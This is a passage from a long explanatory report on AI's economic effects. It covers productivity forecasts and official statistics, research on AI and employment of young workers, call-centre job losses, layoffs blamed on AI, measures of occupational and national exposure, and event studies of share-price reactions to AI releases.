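The share of tasks matters most because it could rise more than twentyfold before reaching 100%, while the average saving could rise only sevenfold. Cautious and moderately optimistic economists therefore disagree mostly about how much of the economy's work AI will do within ten years, rather than how much time it saves on each task.

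*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimated that chatbots could save at least a quarter of the time on about 7,200 of the 18,800 tasks, or 38%, in the US government's database of occupations. This share counts every task equally, whatever its value, and is based on the responses of a language model playing the part of a worker. It also measures what AI could do, whereas Acemoglu tried to estimate what firms would find worth doing with it.

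### Why test scores are a poor guide

AI models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests) have risen quickly. They are a poor guide to models' effect on the economy because most work is unlike the tests. Wan and colleagues cite a finding that 39.7% of benchmark effort goes into subjects such as mathematics and coding, while the related occupations make up only 3.5% of American jobs. They think this mismatch is a central reason models' economic impact remains unclear, but they did not test this.

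A capable model can still save little time. A common way to measure exposure is to ask whether a model has the abilities a task requires. For a restaurant host who takes reservations, this method gives a time saving of 80% to 100%. Wan and colleagues instead had a language model describe each step of the job and how long it takes, and they estimated a saving of 0% to 25%. A chatbot can write a message to a waiting customer, but it can't send the message or see who is on the list unless someone connects it to the restaurant's system.

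According to the step-by-step method, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations across the economy, compared with 69% under the older method. Physical work was the most common obstacle. Others included privacy rules and private company systems, which a better model alone would not remove.

People also made little or no use of Claude for 79% of the tasks where Wan and colleagues predicted a substantial saving. Workers may use other products for some of these tasks, and the simulation may overestimate the savings on others. Even so, the gap suggests that productivity could rise for years without better models if firms learned to use the current ones.

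### Amodei's forecast

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could enable sustained economic growth of 10% to 20% a year. Acemoglu's calculation implied that AI would raise GDP by a total of 0.9% to 1.6% over a decade, including the effect of the extra investment that higher productivity would attract.

An economy growing 10% a year would be 2.6 times as large after ten years, and one growing 20% a year would be 6.2 times as large. No country at the technological frontier has grown that fast for long, although China managed about 10% for decades by adopting methods that richer countries had developed.

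Amodei's forecast requires gains that continue year after year, because a one-time cut in the cost of today's tasks would raise output too little. Acemoglu's equation is accurate only for small changes, but a more exact calculation of the last case in the table still raises output by only about a third in total. Continuing gains are plausible only if AI takes over much of scientific and industrial research. If AI designs better chips and better AI that speed up the next round of research, each year's gain can help produce the next. Companies would also need to build computers and robots much faster than a human workforce can grow.

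Bottlenecks could still hold growth back. Suppose AI does half of all work for free, but every product also needs the other half, which only people can do. Once all workers have moved to that half, output can at most double. AI would have to take over about 61% of work for output to reach 2.6 times its original level, and about 84% for it to reach 6.2 times. Much of that work is physical, and some of it depends on clinical trials, building permits or new power lines.

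AI has already answered open questions in physics, but the best agent as of July 2026 failed at most freelance projects. The productivity data so far are much closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to Amodei's. However, they are weak evidence against Amodei's forecast because it concerns AI much more capable than anything most firms have used. Amodei also leads a company whose value depends on investors believing a forecast like his.

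### The official figures

American labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. Output grew at the same rate, while hours did not change. These figures exclude farms and the government. The Bureau raised its first estimate of 3.6% mainly because output had been revised up, partly due to new data on software prices. The same revision raised GDP growth.

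Quarterly figures are erratic, so longer periods are more useful. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has recovered from a weak period, but only to about its historical average. If the 1.5% rate had continued, Americans would now produce about 5% less per hour.

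AI could plausibly explain part of the recovery. About 43% of American workers used generative AI on the job in early 2026. If each saved one hour in a 40-hour week and used it to produce more, national productivity would be about 1.1% higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add nearly 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

But the timing suggests other causes matter more. Productivity growth over the latest year was barely faster than the average since 2019, and few people used generative AI in the first half of that period. Most executives also report no effect from AI. In mid-2026, Federal Reserve economists judged that AI's effect on productivity across the economy was still small. Labour productivity can also rise because companies buy more equipment, which they have been doing on a huge scale.

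Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, while productivity at all non-financial corporations rose by 5.0%. AI could explain this difference if it helps office workers more than factory workers, but so could many other things. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Whatever caused the productivity gains, a government that wants most people to benefit from them can't assume that wages will keep up with productivity.

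### The productivity J-curve

Official figures may also not yet show gains that are on the way. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity falls after firms adopt a major new technology and rises later. Firms first have to redesign jobs, organise their data and train people. This work is an investment in future output, but statisticians record much of it as an ordinary cost.

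Suppose 100 workers make 100 machines a year. In the first year with AI, ten of them spend all their time reorganising the factory, so the firm makes only 90 machines. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics don't count the better way of working that the ten have created. The next year all 100 return to production and make 110 machines. Measured productivity rises by 22%, from 90 to 110, which overstates that year's improvement, because the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started.

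Electricity followed a similar path. Many factories first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big improvement came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Wan and colleagues likewise say that people use language models for less than the models could do because firms need time to develop new skills and ways of working.

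People can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result, because a technology that never raises productivity also begins with high costs and no gains. In early 2025, the developers in METR's original group took 19% longer with AI than without it. Ten of them returned later that year and took 18% less time with AI. They may have learned to use it better, but improved models could have had the same effect.

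Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms use AI more, but those firms may have been more productive before they adopted it. A more convincing test would follow firms for several years to check whether early adopters become more productive than similar firms that waited. The Census Bureau surveys each business in its panel every 12 weeks, so linking the answers to records of sales and hours would be a good start.

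## Measured effects on jobs

When AI makes workers more productive, their employer can sell more with the same staff or sell the same amount with fewer people, so productivity figures can't show whether AI creates or destroys jobs. Employment records show no large loss of jobs across the economy so far, but young people have found it harder to get work in occupations that AI could change.

### How AI changes employment

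AI can replace tasks that people were paid to do, such as telling customers where their parcels are. It can make workers more productive, for instance by suggesting answers to a support agent. It can also create demand for new work, such as checking what a chatbot has written. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that 17% of Danish chatbot users whose employers supported chatbot use had taken on entirely new tasks because of the tools, compared with 8% of users whose employers did not.

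AI reduces the need for workers when it replaces tasks and increases it when it creates new work. Higher productivity can raise or lower that need, depending on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose a firm's 100 bookkeepers each look after 10 clients, or 1,000 in total. AI makes them 25% more productive, so each can look after 12.5 clients, and the labour cost per client falls by 20%. If labour is the firm's only cost and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, its price falls by 20%.

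| Change in clients after the price cut | Clients | Bookkeepers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 |
| 10% more | 1,100 | 88 |
| 25% more | 1,250 | 100 |
| 50% more | 1,500 | 120 |

The firm keeps all its staff only if it gains 25% more clients. Gaining them is harder if wages are half of its costs, because its price then falls by only 10%. If it keeps the saving as profit, it has no lower price to attract clients and needs only 80 bookkeepers.

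Lower prices probably increase demand for bookkeeping only a little, since a company needs its accounts done only once. They may increase demand for software a lot, because many programs that people would like are too expensive to write today. Hiring at one firm is also a poor guide to hiring across its industry, because the firm's new clients may come from rivals that then lay people off.

### American payroll records

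The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing some people's chances of a job comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using 2023 scores from researchers at OpenAI, and compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths with workers of the same age in the other three.

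Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. For every 100 workers each group had at the start, the exposed group had 89 at the end and the other had 110, so the exposed group was 19% smaller than if it had grown as fast as the other. That gap was 15% in July 2025.

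Employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10% among people aged 35 to 49, so a collapse in demand for software or customer service is unlikely to explain the weaker employment among young workers. The difference came from hiring, which slowed more for young people in exposed occupations than in others. Young workers already in exposed jobs did not leave them more often than before.

Employers have not cut pay in the same way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between young workers more exposed to AI and those less exposed, including among new hires. But base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that are also the most exposed.

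The best reason to suspect that AI caused the losses is that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to AI, while occupations where AI mostly assists people showed no such decline. This distinction comes from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. One possible explanation is that models are good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate can offer, and worse at what people learn through years of practice.

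Still, the size of the gap is uncertain, and the paper does not claim that AI caused it. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations compared with the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in a large national survey, where the gap was not statistically significant.

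*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* may also overstate the loss of work because it measures one group against the other. If each group had 100 young people, and five in the exposed group had taken less exposed jobs instead, the groups would have 95 and 105 members. That is a shortfall of nearly 10%, although nobody was out of work. The researchers found no meaningful change in how often young workers switch between the groups, but that measure misses a graduate who becomes a waiter because no one will hire her as a programmer, since she never had the exposed job.

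*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked for the hiring slowdown in another national survey, which follows people from month to month. It found that the rate at which young people without a job entered the most exposed occupations barely changed relative to workers aged 30 to 49. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 25% fall in hiring of these young people.

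### Studies that found little effect

The strongest evidence against blaming AI comes from a Danish study that identified which workers used it. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes in both for chatbot users and similar non-users.

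The average effect on both was close to zero. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers could rule out a change of more than 2% in either direction, and they found no effect even among daily users. One reason hours did not fall is that 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had also fallen in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces encouraging chatbot use were not responsible for the decline. If AI were replacing young workers, those workplaces should have had the largest losses.

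This result doesn't settle the matter, for three reasons. The records end in December 2024, when models were much weaker, and the American gap has widened since. The comparison is also less clear because about 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to support chatbot use had used one at work anyway. And a firm may stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI, because it expects AI to do their work soon.

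The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, looks for signs of disruption across the whole American job market. Its 2025 study with the Brookings Institution, a think tank, sorted jobs by high, medium and low exposure to AI. The share of workers in each group had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and people from exposed jobs did not make up a growing share of the unemployed, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change began before AI was widely used, according to the lab's findings in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*.

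Yale's June 2026 update still found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the Yale lab compares the pattern with the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, although AI's early effect looks somewhat sharper.

Yale's result and the payroll study can both be right, because few workers are aged 22 to 25. They make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. If their employment in those occupations had kept pace with the others, they would now hold about 12 more jobs for every 100 they held in 2022. That shortfall is at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed in national totals, even though it is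 serious for the people who can't start a career.

### Other explanations

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to isolate because of when it was released. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates eight months earlier, companies were correcting their pandemic hiring, and many office jobs had moved online. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that each would have affected similarly. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, at firms with records since 2018.

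| What the comparison allows for | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, partly because the occupations that high rates hurt most, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make or build things, so it may miss some of the effect on software companies. But the gap kept growing after rates had begun to fall.

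The pandemic explains part of the relative decline in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI, but not the most recent part. These occupations did unusually well in 2020, and young workers' employment in them rose 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. If companies had only been correcting their earlier hiring, the decline should have stopped then, but it has continued for more than three years.

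Researchers still dispute how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. A 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, discussed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that the link is much weaker after accounting for remote work. The study used online professional profiles and job advertisements, which may be why its results differ from those based on payroll data.

Of the three controls, education matters most. It halves the gap, and with all three the gap is no longer statistically significant. Young graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling. But if AI replaces the knowledge people acquire at university, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

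The effects of outsourcing are hard to separate from those of AI because both replace work that people do through a screen. A company that moves its support staff from Ohio to Manila cuts the same American jobs as one that buys a chatbot. But outsourcing can't be the whole explanation, since young workers also lost ground in jobs exposed to AI that nobody can do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

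The Danish comparison avoids many of these problems because chatbot users and non-users faced the same interest rates. Yale's comparison does not, and it could instead understate the jobs lost to AI if other hiring, such as for data centre construction, offset them.

AI has probably caused some of the lost openings for young workers, but nobody knows how many. The evidence that it has harmed exposed occupations as a whole is much weaker. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all workers in the sample.

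### Call centres

Call centres are an exception, because their total employment is falling. The number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026. From 2009 until two years ago, every quarter ended with at least as many workers as a year earlier. All eight quarters since have ended with fewer, and the latest year-on-year fall was the steepest.

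The decline began in rich countries around the time AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in line with other office work. Since ChatGPT's release, it has stalled or fallen while other office jobs have kept growing, so a general slowdown is unlikely to be the cause. Employers are trying to save money with AI. The head of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

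Revelio Labs also tracked people who left call centres in the middle-income countries. Half of those who moved to another job went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. These shares exclude anyone who found no new job. The losses matter beyond the industry because call centres have often given women and young people in poorer countries their first formal office job.

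Yet the contact centre industry is growing in the Philippines, one of its main locations. Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026) reports that the industry association counted 1.68 million workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024, and expects about 1.73 million in 2026.

Both sets of figures can be correct. The association's count includes other outsourced office work and stops a year earlier. The Philippines can also gain jobs while the world loses them if companies in rich countries send more of their remaining calls there. AI may encourage this shift. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI is making labour easier to trade across borders in the same way.

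Jobs in the Philippines have grown, but firms might have hired even more people without AI. The wider outsourcing industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. But the economist J.C. Punongbayan calculates in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the old target required growth of 9.6% a year, compared with actual growth of 3.7%. The new target requires about 4%, so the cut may only correct an unrealistic plan. He also points to American proposals to keep call centres in the United States, which could discourage expansion in Manila regardless of what AI can do.

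### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, 28% of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the first 11 months of 2026, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025.

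Over the same 11 months, announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41%, to 692,510. Part of the rise in AI's share may therefore reflect a change in how companies explain cuts they would have made anyway. The numbers are also small for a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month.

A few announcements can greatly change the monthly figure. Employers attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI in October and about 16 times as many in November, a rise too large to be explained by a month's progress in AI. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly because of AI. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) records that Ohio, the company's home state, accounted for 15,790 of that month's announced cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. One company may therefore explain much of the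 rise, and many of the people whose jobs it plans to cut will keep them for years.

Employers' explanations for job cuts are unreliable because nobody checks them and executives have reasons to distort them. Telling investors that AI has made a company more efficient sounds better than admitting that sales are weak or that managers hired too many people. A company worried about public anger may instead hide AI's role by calling the cuts a restructuring.

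An employer that blames AI for job cuts is more credible if it can say which work AI now does. Challenger's firm and the labour data company Lightcast ask for this detail, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Such explanations are also more credible now that they come from more industries. Technology companies such as Block, Snap and Atlassian made many of the earlier announcements, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). They may have wanted to advertise AI as well as use it. An insurer such as Allstate, which cited AI in November, has less reason to advertise it.

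Counts of layoffs also miss the main effect in the payroll study, which is reduced hiring. If a bank cuts its graduate hiring from 50 a year to 20, for example, the layoff count doesn't change.

### Total employment in late 2026

The American job market is weak but shows no sign of AI replacing workers en masse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and the government removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Job growth has averaged 71,000 a month this year.

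Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). It fell partly because 178,000 people left the labour force, which is not a sign of a stronger job market. But the economist Dean Baker points out that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Slow job growth is therefore weaker evidence of falling demand for workers than it would have been a few years ago. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

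ADP's count of private-sector jobs rose by 76,000 in November. In its data, construction, education and health care had added jobs in every month of 2026, while professional and business services, which include many office jobs exposed to AI, had shrunk over the year (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026). This pattern is consistent with AI reducing the need for office staff, but health care and construction may also be adding jobs because an ageing population needs more nurses and data centres need builders.

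Base pay rose 3.3% over the year, less than October's inflation rate of 3.8% reported in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The payroll study found little connection between base pay and exposure to AI, so there is no particular reason to blame AI for the shortfall.

### Why governments act before the losses appear

In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. At 10%, about ten million more Americans would be out of work than at today's rate of 4.0%. The five years run until 2030, so today's rate does not refute the forecast. A government that thinks the forecast has even a small chance of being right has reason to prepare.

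If governments wait for clear statistics, they will have little time to respond. Young people who never get a first job don't appear in counts of layoffs, and those who stay at university or take other work may not count as unemployed. Governments need years to build training programmes or change unemployment insurance. They would have to pay for these just as tax revenue fell, since most American federal revenue comes from taxes on people's incomes and wages. This is one argument for proposals to share AI companies' profits with citizens.

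Politicians also respond to fear and to visible local losses. A plan to cut thousands of jobs in Ohio makes the news there immediately, but economists may need years to agree on whether AI has reduced graduate hiring. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects them to expand education and training and to encourage companies to make fewer AI-related layoffs.

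Acting on a forecast can waste money, because a government may train people for jobs that AI then takes over. Punongbayan wants governments to base public training on demand that employers can demonstrate, and to judge it by whether people find work, keep it and earn more. Where AI has taken over the simple tasks that beginners used to learn from, he recommends paid apprenticeships. These would help young workers even if high interest rates were the main reason for weak hiring. A tax to discourage companies from replacing staff with AI would make sense only if AI were the cause of the weak hiring.

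## The industries most exposed

AI seems to have reduced the number of jobs in call centres without causing large job losses across the economy, so its effects differ between industries. An industry may be exposed because AI could do its work, change what investors think its companies are worth, or help someone attack it. Governments need to know which of these risks an industry faces, because retraining, which may help a call-centre worker, does nothing to protect a power station from hackers.

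### Exposure through work

Most measures of exposure start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Researchers rate each task, weight each rating by the task's importance to the job, and add up the results. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) uses a version in which a task scores 1 if a language model can do it directly, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

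The table works this out for an invented insurance claims handler with three tasks.

| Task | Importance | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to customers | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Checking claims against company records | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Inspecting damaged buildings | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | 0.65 |

An industry's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by pay or number of workers. Suppose insurers pay 40% of their wages to claims handlers, who score 0.65, 40% to sales agents, who score 0.5, and 20% to other staff, who score 0.2. The industry then scores 0.26 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.50. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* uses payrolls from 2019 to 2021 as weights so that companies' reactions to ChatGPT can't affect their scores.

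A task usually counts as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, so a score of 0.65 doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. If the weights are shares of working time and AI halves the time for each exposed task, the claims handler saves 25% of her time with the model alone and 40% with the extra software.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that giving half a point to tasks that need extra software is a choice about how much unrealised potential to count. The claims handler would score 0.80 if those tasks got full credit and 0.50 if they got none. Averaging also doesn't account for bottlenecks. If she has to inspect the building before settling a claim, writing letters faster won't shorten the queue for inspections.

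Scores also go out of date as models improve. Many researchers ask a language model to rate tasks, and its ratings may reflect outdated information about what AI can do. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) instead has models look up evidence about current AI agents before rating each task, which also lets others check the reasons for a score.

### Differences between countries

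*The Jagged Global Economy* applies the same kind of calculation to 141 countries. Its occupation scores come from researchers at the International Labour Organization, who asked 1,640 workers about AI's potential to automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers then trained a model to rate the remaining tasks. A country's exposure is:

n = Σ(c × e) ÷ Σc

Here e is an occupation's score and c is the number of people in the country who do it. Luxembourg scores highest, at 0.37, partly because so many of its people work in finance. The United States scores 0.32, India 0.22 and Burundi, the lowest, 0.14. These scores are on a different scale from the claims handler's score.

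The share of office and knowledge work explains 91% of the variation in AI exposure between countries. This work makes up 61% of employment in the United States and 14% in India. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with suitable data, because more of them work in offices and sales. In India and Pakistan, where women are more likely to farm, men are more exposed.

The scores predict actual AI use well on their own, but they add almost nothing once the researchers account for national income and the share of office jobs. A government could learn nearly as much about likely AI use from those two figures.

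A country can also be exposed through its emigrants, because families at home lose income when relatives abroad lose their jobs. Tajikistan received remittances equal to 48% of its GDP in 2024, mostly from Russia, where jobs are more exposed to AI. Adjusting for remittances raises Tajikistan's exposure score from 0.222 to 0.300. The adjustment looks too large, because it puts Tajikistan slightly above Russia's 0.298 even though Tajikistan still earns most of its income at home.

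The comparison treats an occupation as the same in every country, though an accountant in Nairobi may do different work from one in New York. It also uses broad occupational groups, one of which combines lawyers with musicians, and it has no scores for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia.

### Exposure through market value

Share prices offer a second measure, because they show how investors think AI will affect a company's profits. An event study looks at the price around a piece of news and removes the part of the change that the whole market explains. What remains is the abnormal return:

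AR = R − (α + βRm)

R is the share's return that day and Rm is the market's. α is the share's expected return when the market doesn't move, and β is how much the share usually moves for each 1% move in the market. Researchers estimate α and β from earlier data. *The Price of Permission* (2026), for instance, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event it studies, so the event can't influence the estimates.

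The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It charged $0.55 for a million tokens of input, against $15 for OpenAI's closest competing model, and reported very low training costs. Investors feared that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 16.86%, reducing its market value by $589 billion, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The S&P 500 fell 1.5% that day.

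Assume that Nvidia's α was 0.1% and its β was 2. Its abnormal return was then:

AR = −16.9% − (0.1% + 2 × −1.5%) = −14.0%

On these assumptions, news specific to Nvidia or its industry cost shareholders about $490 billion, and the general fall in the market cost them the rest. Changing β makes little difference, since a value of 1.5 gives an abnormal return of about −15% and 2.5 gives about −13%. But Nvidia made up around 7% of the S&P 500, so its own fall caused over two-thirds of the index's. Subtracting the whole market movement therefore removes some of the effect being measured. Comparing Nvidia with the rest of the index gives an abnormal return nearer −16%.

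The method also can't prove that DeepSeek caused the fall. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that companies were reporting earnings at the time, and that prices moved a week after the release, once people had seen how popular and cheap the model was. A study of only the days around the release would have missed the reaction.

The pattern across companies supports the usual explanation, that investors expected lower demand for chips. An index of chipmakers fell 9.1%, while Meta, which buys chips to run its own AI, rose 1.9%. When another Chinese company released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the S&P 500 again fell 1.5%, but Nvidia fell only 4.6%. Kimi K3 was nearly as good as the best American models and cost more to run than other cheap models, so investors had little reason to expect lower demand for chips. Rival Chinese developers fell the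 most, including Zhipu AI, which lost 35.1%. Other events, such as renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, also affected prices that week.

Cheaper AI can benefit the companies that use it. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper, found that American companies exposed to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to others in the days after R1's release. Companies that supply AI models and hardware had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Zhao measured exposure by counting AI terms in companies' calls with investors. The typical company had used none, so even occasional mentions put a company in the exposed group. The measure may therefore reflect managers' interest in AI more than AI's ability to do their employees' work.

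### The fall in software shares in 2026

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. One reviewed contracts and checked compliance, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. Others covered sales, marketing and data analysis. Shares in companies that sell software and information for this kind of work were already falling, and on 3 February they fell much further.

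| Company | Business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal data and news | Nearly 18% |
| RELX | Legal and scientific data | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and tax data | About 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |

These figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). The S&P 500 fell only 0.84% that day, so the broader market's decline explains little of the losses. Two days later Anthropic released a Claude update for financial analysis, and financial-services shares fell too, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that an index of American software and services companies lost $830 billion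 over six trading days.

The plug-ins were probably the trigger rather than the whole cause. Thomson Reuters had already lost 22% in 2025, and RELX had been falling since its peak that February. Investors mainly feared that customers would use AI to build their own software or would need fewer licences. Many software companies charge for each user, so if AI lets a law firm do the same work with 80 people instead of 100, the firm may cut its payments by 20% even if it keeps the software.

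The software index fell more than 26% between late January and its low in April, but by 6 October it was up 5% for the year, according to Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. Analysts raised their forecast for the industry's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% in March to 20.6% by October. The recovery doesn't prove that fears of AI disruption were wrong. One strategist told Reuters that the real test could come in late 2027, when more data centres will be available to run AI that writes software.

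The recovery was also uneven. By late November the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike were up 89% and 72% for the year, while Salesforce and Adobe were down by more than 30% and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, was down 58%, according to Herbert (2026) in the Financial Times. Investors had become more confident in companies with loyal customers or data that nobody else has. AI hurt Intuit but helped the security companies, which sell protection against AI-assisted attacks.

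By then, investors were more worried about chips. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, had fallen 20% from its October peak by 25 November. Six chip companies accounted for over 60% of that fall, and Nvidia alone for about 23%, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100较纪录高点跌20%逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元市值蒸发，芯片股领跌* (2026). Spending on AI had turned cash flow negative at large companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, and several opponents of new data centres had won in the midterm elections. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also left and soon returned, and Nvidia's shares rose 31% on the Monday after his return. An event study of AI news in those weeks would have to separate its effects from those of the news about Huang.

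Chip stocks fell more than 10% for a second straight month, which had last happened in 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The swings continued into December, when the main chip index climbed above 10,000 and then lost 6.4% the next day, 4 December (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

### Why a fall in price is a forecast

A share's price depends on expected future payments, so it can fall sharply before the company loses any customers. In the earlier example of a share worth $25, a new AI product that cut expected growth from 5% a year to 4% would lower the price by a fifth, to $20, even if sales and profits had not yet changed.

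The forecast may be wrong. In the 18 months after DeepSeek's release, demand for AI chips did not fall, and Taboga suggests that lower prices led people to use more AI. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) looked at AI's programming ability, new software projects and share prices, but could not establish whether customers were replacing paid software with tools they built themselves. To measure a loss, researchers would need records of cancelled contracts or lower sales, and a way to show that AI caused them.

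Academic studies find that exposure to AI can raise a company's value. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) found that a portfolio betting on companies whose workers had exposed jobs, and against companies whose workers did not, earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Investors apparently expected the exposed companies to save on labour. The paper also found that this effect was separate from AI's effect on what a company sells. A software company faces both, because AI makes its programmers more productive but may also let its customers do without its software.

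*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures a company's exposure by how closely its share price moves with growth in AI use. The usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 models but handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, much of it by programmers. Between January 2024 and April 2026, shares in the most exposed fifth of American companies returned 0.6% a week more than shares in the least exposed fifth. That would be about 37% a year, which is far too much to last, and the researchers warn that their data cover an early and unusual period.

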